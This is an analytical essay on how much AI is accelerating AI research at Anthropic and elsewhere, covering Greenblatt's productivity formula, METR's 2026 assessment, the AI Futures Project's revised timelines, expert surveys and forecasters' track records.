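Greenblatt starts from a simple case. If staff worked X times faster and also had X times as much computing power for experiments, research would go X times faster. If only one of the two increases, the gain is smaller, and he guesses that

research speed = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Here both inputs equal one when they are at their normal level. Research on better methods produces about two-thirds of AI progress, in his view, and larger training runs produce the rest. So if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate,

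overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

A 4x labour speedup makes research about 2.1 times faster and overall progress nearly 1.8 times faster. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and thinks a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 is somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to several of the estimates, with experiment compute at its normal level.

| Labour speedup | Where the figure comes from | Overall progress | With a labour exponent of 0.3 to 0.7 |
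|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | OpenAI's survey, relative to GPT-5.2 | 1.10x | 1.05x to 1.13x |
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess | 1.18x | 1.09x to 1.24x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's estimate from code | 1.44x | 1.21x to 1.60x |
| 4x | Anthropic's March poll, taken literally | 1.76x | 1.34x to 2.09x |
| 7x | Tadepalli's earlier analysis | 2.28x | 1.53x to 2.94x |

Tadepalli also used Greenblatt's model and got 1.10x to 1.12x from OpenAI's survey, in line with the table. For a 7x labour speedup, however, Tadepalli reported a gain of about 1.6x, near the bottom of the range. The central formula gives 2.3x, so the lower figure must include some further adjustment, possibly for diminishing returns to research, which Greenblatt deliberately left out.

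People who agree about labour uplift can therefore still disagree about how much faster AI is improving. Greenblatt thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a labour speedup of about 5.3x, and that the AI Futures Model would require about 8x. Anthropic said that doubling the pace this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would mean about 40x if the 4x in its poll was a labour speedup. Greenblatt found that hard to believe, but allowed that Anthropic might mean the number its staff would report in a poll rather than the labour speedup itself.

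Data from OpenAI show why faster coding might not speed up research to the same degree. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but OpenAI warned that its computing power had also grown a lot. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) noted that, in the November data, code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is the pattern one would expect if computing power were limiting researchers, though they might instead be running better experiments rather than more of them.

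### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's main objection to crediting AI with Anthropic's recent acceleration concerns this second input. METR had concluded that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but it had not ruled out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much of that as its usual trend would predict, Greenblatt's formula gives

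2/3 × 2^0.45 + 1/3 ≈ 1.24

Overall progress would be 24% faster even without any help from AI. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute has very probably grown faster than usual, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. It would be strange for Anthropic to see a large speedup and not do this.

This considerably changes how much uplift one has to assume. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The formula implies that this would take a labour speedup of 5.3x if experiment compute was on trend, but only 3x if compute was twice the trend. Extra compute could hardly explain the whole doubling, because without any labour speedup Anthropic would have needed nearly eight times its usual amount.

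If Anthropic moved chips to its researchers because AI had made them more productive, some of that 24% is an indirect effect of AI, even though it is not labour uplift. Forecasters still have to separate the effect of moving chips from labour uplift, because a company will eventually run out of chips to move from other uses, while labour uplift should keep rising as the models improve.

### Could staff really be seven times faster?

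Tadepalli had once used the 7x figure without much worry, then worked out what it implied. In Greenblatt's formula, a 7x labour speedup helps research as much as multiplying experiment compute by nearly 11. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its frontier AI models. If making everyone twice as fast is worth as much as having four times as many people, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the models. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

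Tadepalli offers two reasons people might report such numbers anyway. They may remember an unusually good stretch of work. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours and thought it would have taken a full working week without AI, a 5x speedup that did not apply to the rest of the job. Asking people for a multiple may also encourage large answers, since someone who reports being 12x as productive might hesitate to say they are "1,100% more productive".

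The thought experiment is persuasive against 12x, but Greenblatt trusted the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and losing 98% of the researchers is a fiftyfold cut. The comparison with OpenAI's survey is also weaker than it looks, because of the GPT-5.2 baseline and because Anthropic's staff may have better internal models or use them differently. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is above 1.3x, though not far above it.

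The best case for the high reports is that they fit a faster rate of improvement in the models themselves. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), published the day after METR's report, draws on METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's policy defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, for reasons plausibly to do with AI. According to Tadepalli, Cotra used the October polls to calculate that AI uplift alone could account for the faster progress, assuming that experiment compute had stayed on trend. The polls may be poor evidence by themselves, but a large labour speedup would explain why the models improved faster.

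The trend in Anthropic's surveys points the same way. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, and a constant tendency to exaggerate cannot explain a rise. But if staff always report twice the true figure, AI was slowing them down at the start and speeding them up 2x at the end. The surveys for two of Anthropic's earlier models also had fewer than 20 respondents each, so part of the increase could come from asking different people.

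A moderate labour speedup can explain the evidence about as well as a very high one. If staff work 2.5 times faster, as Kwa estimated, and have 2.5 times as much experiment compute as the trend would predict, research goes 2.5 times faster and overall progress doubles. With a labour speedup of only 1.3x, the same doubling would take more than five times the experiment compute the trend would predict. A labour speedup of 2x to 3x at Anthropic therefore seems more likely than 1.3x or 7x, but outsiders can't check this unless Anthropic publishes how much compute its experiments use.

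### A better shared measurement

Greenblatt called current uplift "a particularly tractable empirical crux". He wrote that if he came to believe AI was speeding up labour 4x, his median for an Automated Coder would move from 4 years away to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already closer to the milestone than he had thought. He also expected some people at Anthropic to move their dates later if the speedup turned out to be lower than they believed.

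He wanted an outside group to put the same questions to staff, managers and leaders at every major AI company, and to publish the wording and how long people took to answer. He cared less about a representative sample than about finding people who understood exactly what each kind of uplift meant. METR likewise recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, and asking about value instead of speed. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly and compare their predictions for a given year with what they report when that year arrives.

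The trades in OpenAI's survey would make a good common question if every company used the same baselines. Each company could ask its researchers how much compute or headcount they would give up to avoid working without AI, and then how much to avoid working with one fixed older model. The answers would still be hypothetical. METR has suggested asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI tools for a month, and then actually taking the tools away from some of them. If a company did this with whole teams chosen at random, it could measure the effect on the teams' research as well as on individual tasks. The experiment would be expensive, and more so each year as working without AI gets slower.

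Companies could also publish how fast their experiment compute is growing, which would let forecasters separate its effect from that of AI labour. To measure acceleration across the field, METR has looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which do not depend on people's estimates of their own productivity. Such records would also help estimate the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, which staff surveys cannot measure. Two forecasters who agreed on a 4x labour speedup but used different exponents could still disagree about whether AI progress was 1.3 or 2.1 times faster.

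## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic and how forecasters responded

Until late 2026, outsiders estimating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic had to rely mostly on staff polls and counts of merged code. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside the company with access to internal records. Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The findings came out on 5 November.

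### Twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR does not know how far it applies to broader abilities. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result more broadly, saying Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

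The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. At METR's ratio, the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

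That interval understates the uncertainty because it is based on only one way of analysing the data. When METR analysed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x, and METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's older models may understate how good those models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

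Analysts also disagree about the shape of the trend. The models Anthropic has released, taken alone, are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this reading fails when METR's data on internal models are included, which raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. Over the next year, METR's line would rise 29 points and dprkay's about 25.

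After METR's report came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of comments, offered a rival explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from the same change in training method, a year later. This might also help explain the 1.4x figure, since most of METR's baseline period falls after OpenAI's acceleration.

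### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It accepts that other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, as nostalgebraist argues, but thinks AI mostly sustains the pace now. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

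Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

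A forecaster would want these quantities as inputs to a model. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR was ruling out a bottleneck for six months or for three years.

Outsiders therefore have to judge METR's conclusions partly by its expertise and independence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes its finding more believable than if the team had expected it. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Even full disclosure might not have produced agreement.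 METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

Anthropic's earlier statements show how much a forecast can depend on which evidence the forecaster has seen. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean a factor of 1.3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*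 (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let more people see the full evidence.

### From 2x to 1.7x

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a new forecast based largely on it. They first needed a number that their model also produces, the factor by which AI alone speeds up overall progress, and they put it at 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. (Splitting a doubling by ratios gives much the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.)

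In Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x gain in overall progress requires a labour speedup of about 3.7x if experiment compute stays at its normal level. Cotra started from a range around METR's full doubling and arrived at a higher labour speedup of about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty either way. She estimated that for overall progress to double, research methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speedup has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raised the figure because a company that has already used up its easiest ideas needs more help to keep up the pace.

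The 1.7x figure also depends on how one interprets METR's evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. The table applies the same calculation to several interpretations.

| Reading | Overall pace | AI's share of the increase | Pace due to AI alone |
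|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x | 80% | 1.7x |
| Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.3x | 80% | 1.2x |
| High figure that would not surprise METR | 3x | 80% | 2.6x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x |
| dprkay's jump followed by faster growth | 1.63x | 80% | 1.5x |
| Tadepalli's share for AI | 1.9x | under 50% | under 1.5x |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. The figures in the second and fourth rows would have surprised hardly anyone, and a forecaster who preferred them would have had little reason to change their predicted date.

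### Keeping only the futures that match

Each run of the AI Futures Model simulates a future with its own figure for how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by then. Lifland and colleagues conditioned on METR's estimate, keeping only the runs that matched it, and checked when those runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The median date was February 2027.

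Conditioning on METR's figure also changes the estimates of other quantities. In the runs that remained, AI usually had better research taste than the group's simpler calculations assumed, and in the median run its taste already matched a median researcher's. The forecasters inferred this from METR's figure using the model's link between research taste and the pace of progress, so if that link is wrong, the inference is wrong too.

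The group then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2x in May. This made the dates later, because the runs that met only the November condition had typically been growing faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months. That rise is still fast, since the part of the speedup above 1x grows 3.5-fold, doubling about every 3.3 months.

Keeping only the runs that match 1.7x treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose instead that a true speedup of 1.7x or more makes METR's findings five times as likely as a lower speedup does. A 4% prior probability of a fast future means odds of 1 to 24. The findings raise those odds to 5 to 24, a probability of only 17%. For that probability to reach 50%, the findings would have to be 24 times as likely in a fast future as in a slow one.

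However, the model gave only a 4% probability to something that then seems to have happened, so its parameters or structure may have been wrong from the start. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion, and they called their analysis highly preliminary. A model with the wrong parameters may still be unreliable after filtering, so it helps that the group also tried several simpler methods.

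| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
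| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The calculation of uplift per ECI point gives December if staff have reported their uplift correctly, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speedup has happened since. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only singularity happens.

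The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. The straight-line extension of research taste is least affected by doubts about how much of the speedup AI caused, since it assumes only that the new pace continues. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic has moved once to a faster but steady pace, that extension could still hold. The filtered model's early date would not, because it depends on AI having caused most of the speedup and on the speedup growing.

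### The same milestone in August and November

The November update unanimously forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. It gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for these forecasts.

Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had written that its timelines had not changed much and that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of where that contribution stood when the scenario began. In November, the group put this contribution five months ahead of the scenario. AI probably did not advance that much in three months, so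 a change in what the forecasters knew must have accounted for much of the difference.

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, so his median was around the end of 2028. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. A SAR must also be able to automate coding, so his median for SAR could be no earlier than that, at least a year after Kokotajlo's. Their co-author Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance that even the Automated Coder would not arrive by January 2035. By November, all three thought SAR more likely than not to arrive in 2027, so their medians all fell in that year. Kokotajlo's had moved earlier by one to two years and Lifland's by at least two.

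Kokotajlo and Lifland had different probability distributions over how fast AI's help with research was growing. Much of that difference stopped mattering once they accepted a measurement of that help and set aside the futures that did not fit it, as should happen when people who share a model accept the same evidence. But they wrote the update together, worked quickly and used the same central estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had interpreted METR's report alone. They still disagreed about TED-AI, where a forecaster at 65% has odds about 3.4 times those of a forecaster at 35%.

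### Responses outside the project

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people were drawing together. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. But he updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point even without more computing power.

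An explosion requires a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour raises total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thought METR's evidence greatly strengthened the case for the first link. It strengthened the case for the second only a little, since it ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments makes extra labour almost useless, but not the more plausible view that the shortage will matter later. On the third link, some of the recent progress came from research becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which suggests that each unit of effort achieves slightly more than he had thought. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the speedup should revise their view of this link more, because the faster progress must then have another explanation. Davidson was still unsure whether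 an explosion would happen, and was less confident that it would than the AI Futures Project.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. His one-in-three estimate is not clearly more cautious than the 35% at the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, because he defines superintelligence as much better than humans at almost everything, which is more than TED-AI requires, and his year ends about six weeks before 2028.

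Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but gave SAR somewhat less than a 50% chance in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz worried that some people treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz made only minor changes after METR's report and thought that others were catching up on evidence they should have used months earlier. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5x speedup, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that research was speeding up.

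This is partly fair, since someone who already believed the companies would learn little from hearing the same thing from METR. But a company that sells AI has reasons to make its progress look fast, and an outside group that had expected a smaller effect can reasonably persuade people the company had not. So two forecasters who trusted Anthropic to different degrees in September could revise their forecasts by very different amounts and end up close together in November.

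Patel changed his forecast more than most. For a year and a half he had argued that AI models were less useful because they lacked basic abilities to learn, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he said he expected it by 2030. He still thought current models were worse than people at almost everything, but he expected AI to become good at AI research early because the field, like mathematics, produces many results that a computer can check. Once AI could do the research, he thought, one year could bring as much progress as the years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

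### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most basic objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, this step is more AI research, so faster research brings both milestones closer. Many people with long timelines think things outside the laboratory will delay AI, such as the difficulty of collecting data on other kinds of work. METR studied how AI contributes to AI research, and Tadepalli argues that its findings give these people no reason to change their minds about the step to TED-AI.

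Two forecasters can agree about METR's evidence and about SAR, yet end up further apart on TED-AI. Suppose both raise their probability of SAR in 2027 from 20% to 60% after reading METR's report. One thinks that if SAR arrives in 2027, there is a 70% chance that TED-AI will follow before 2028, so their probability of TED-AI by then rises from 14% to 42%. The other expects a long search for data and puts that chance at 5%, so their probability rises from 1% to 3%. The gap between their TED-AI forecasts grows from 13 percentage points to 39.

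Patel answers the data objection with a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared the text collections and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in any other field, so an AI that could do their job could presumably do it too. Patel also points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation and turned out to work for many other tasks.

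The study supports Patel's view of pre-training, but filtering text is very different from learning to run a factory or argue a case, where useful records may not exist. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck in tasks without clear answers is generally plausible, but has not thought about it enough to take a firm position. METR's figures cannot settle the question because they cover well-specified tasks at a company whose main work is AI research.

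Tadepalli also counts Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against the AI Futures Project's account. Tadepalli had stopped considering DeepMind a leading competitor because Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have better internal models for helping with research. DeepMind then caught up on public benchmarks with two new Gemini models, although its own results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. If AI help already decided who led, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Its recovery is some evidence against AI help having a very large effect, but DeepMind could have caught up in other ways, and Tadepalli accepts that its internal models are probably still behind.

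Finally, Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", noting that some posted about feeling physically ill when METR's report came out. A forecaster who moves a date earlier on bad news should be willing to move it later on reassuring news, but the two changes need not be the same size. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and sees a 4% chance of a report that would raise this to 60%. For the expected forecast to stay at 20%, the average forecast after all other outcomes should be about 18%. A large jump after METR's report is consistent with this rule. A forecaster breaks the rule by ignoring the many small pieces of reassuring news, such as another quarter in which AI helps researchers no more than expected, and so never making the two-point reduction.

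## Surveys, milestone wording and track records

Most of the forecasters discussed so far know one another and have argued over one another's numbers. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has collected dates from thousands of other AI researchers, who gave them without any such debate. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends the survey to people who have published at leading AI venues. It drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round. Respondents to the 2023 round, which Sarma and colleagues summarise in their review for RAND, gave two dates 69 years apart for what looks like the same achievement.

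### Every task and every occupation

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The other was about "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

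| Milestone | 50% chance, 2022 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 10% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

Taken literally, the second milestone cannot come later than the first, because occupations are made of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Few respondents would have noticed the conflict, because Grace and colleagues asked different people the two questions. The 2047 date is based on 1,714 answers.

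Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's definition requires only that such machines *could* be built. Still, if careful reviewers read "full automation of labor" as being about deployment, some respondents probably did too. Part of the gap may then reflect a belief that employers, regulators and customers will take decades to hand jobs over, even though the question didn't ask about that.

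The dates suggest that an expected delay for deployment does not explain the whole gap. Someone who adds a fixed delay should add about the same number of years each time, but the gap shrank from 104 years to 69 between two surveys taken fourteen months apart. The ratio between the two waits hardly changed, with full automation 3.7 times as far away as high-level machine intelligence in 2022 and 3.9 times as far in 2023. Even the 10% dates in 2023 give a ratio of 3.5. Respondents as a group seem to have treated full automation as a much harder achievement and then shortened both waits by about a third. Perhaps thinking about whole occupations brings obstacles to mind that the phrase "every task" does not. Finding out how much of the 69-year gap comes from wording and how much from beliefs about deployment would require asking the same people for separate feasibility and deployment dates.

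Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the gap puzzling and pointed out that even the earlier milestone is very demanding, since it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. A researcher who expects AI to outperform every mathematician and programmer by 2030, but expects no good robot plumbers until 2050, should answer 2050 or later for that milestone. That researcher could agree on every parameter with a forecaster who gives 2030 for a milestone about AI research.

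The survey also varies how it frames its questions, asking some people for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability and others for the probability that it arrives by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine thousands of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, showed that the published dates depend on the methods used for these steps. When he pooled the two milestones, the combined forecast reached 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. Readers who know only the headline date of 2047 would think that AI researchers give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

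The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. The median date for full automation moved by 48 years in those fourteen months, but that sounds more dramatic than it is, mainly because the date started so far away and the same proportional change covers more years when a date is distant.

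### Ambiguity in the experts' own milestones

Forecasters who build models define their milestones more carefully, but readers have found gaps in those definitions too. The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder milestone by a company's choice between laying off all its human software engineers and giving up AI for coding. One reader of the project's blog objected that no company will ever face that choice. Early on, either option would probably ruin the company, so two forecasters could not settle a dispute by imagining what would happen next. Companies could also fall anywhere along a long range, from one that would collapse without its engineers, to one that could manage after a big setback, to one that has already let them go because they were no longer worth their pay. Unless companies pass through that range quickly, forecasters who have different points in mind will give different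 dates.

Another reader suggested using a milestone that is reached when a company's spending on AI hits some fraction of its payroll. Outsiders could check that more easily, but it would depend on prices. If the cost of running AI halved, the milestone would move further away even though the AI was no less capable. One of the modellers agreed with the first reader about the Automated Coder's weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

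Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match top human experts at "virtually" all cognitive tasks. A third reader called this useless unless someone says how many tasks "virtually" leaves out, and compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at almost the speed of light. METR's simple model gives an idea of how much the cutoff could change a forecast. If effective compute grows steadily and the curve has a middling slope, the odds that AI can do a given research task double about every nine months. Going from 98% of tasks to 99% then takes one doubling, or nine months, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes more than three, or about two and a half years. If AI is by then improving itself very quickly, it might master the last tasks within weeks, so the vagueness matters most to people who expect gradual progress.

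Company forecasts can be vaguer still. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, tried to make this forecast testable. It interpreted the forecast to mean that AI could automate AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would clearly have failed if AI obviously could not do any of these by July 2027.

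Anthropic had not given a probability either. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, elsewhere used words like "could", which might mean 25%. The author assumed 50% for Anthropic and gave 6% as his own estimate. The odds implied by his estimate are about a sixteenth of those implied by 50%, and about a fifth of those implied by 25%. Even his own version of the milestone requires AI to "fully or virtually fully" automate research.

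Unstated conditions create a similar problem. Lifland and colleagues, for example, spelled out their assumption of no deliberate slowdown only in August 2026. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that pushes it past 2027. Their overall probability is 45%. Two people who agree on both numbers could therefore publish forecasts of 60% and 45% if only one of them allows for a slowdown. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but a respondent still has to decide whether an international agreement to pause AI would count.

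People may mean different events by "timelines". Mowshowitz lists six, including AI gaining a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Someone who expects to reach that point long before most jobs disappear can sound much more alarmed than an economist with the same technical forecast.

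### Scoring the forecasters

People would still disagree if the questions were clearer, and one way to choose between their forecasts is to check who has been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel on AI that allows this, because many of its questions can be answered within a year or two. The panellists include AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record on mostly geopolitical questions.

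*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts' forecasts mostly fell far short of the predictions made by the heads of AI companies. It finds that about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty within each expert's own answer, so about half would remain even if the experts all agreed.

The panel also has wording problems. According to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. An expert who is confident about the engineering but doubts the cures has no obvious way to answer. A reader also argued that the post seriously misreported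 the responses, so the 23% is a poor guide to how many experts expect fast progress.

By October 2026, enough of the panel's shorter-term questions had answers for a first comparison of forecasts with results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and the public. The table shows the main comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

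| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
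| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, before formal validation |

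On both benchmarks, Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had usually been slightly too optimistic. Someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast progress well.

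The mathematics forecasts missed by the most. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. According to VentureBeat, researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which implies 2050. The date in the next survey was about four years later. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

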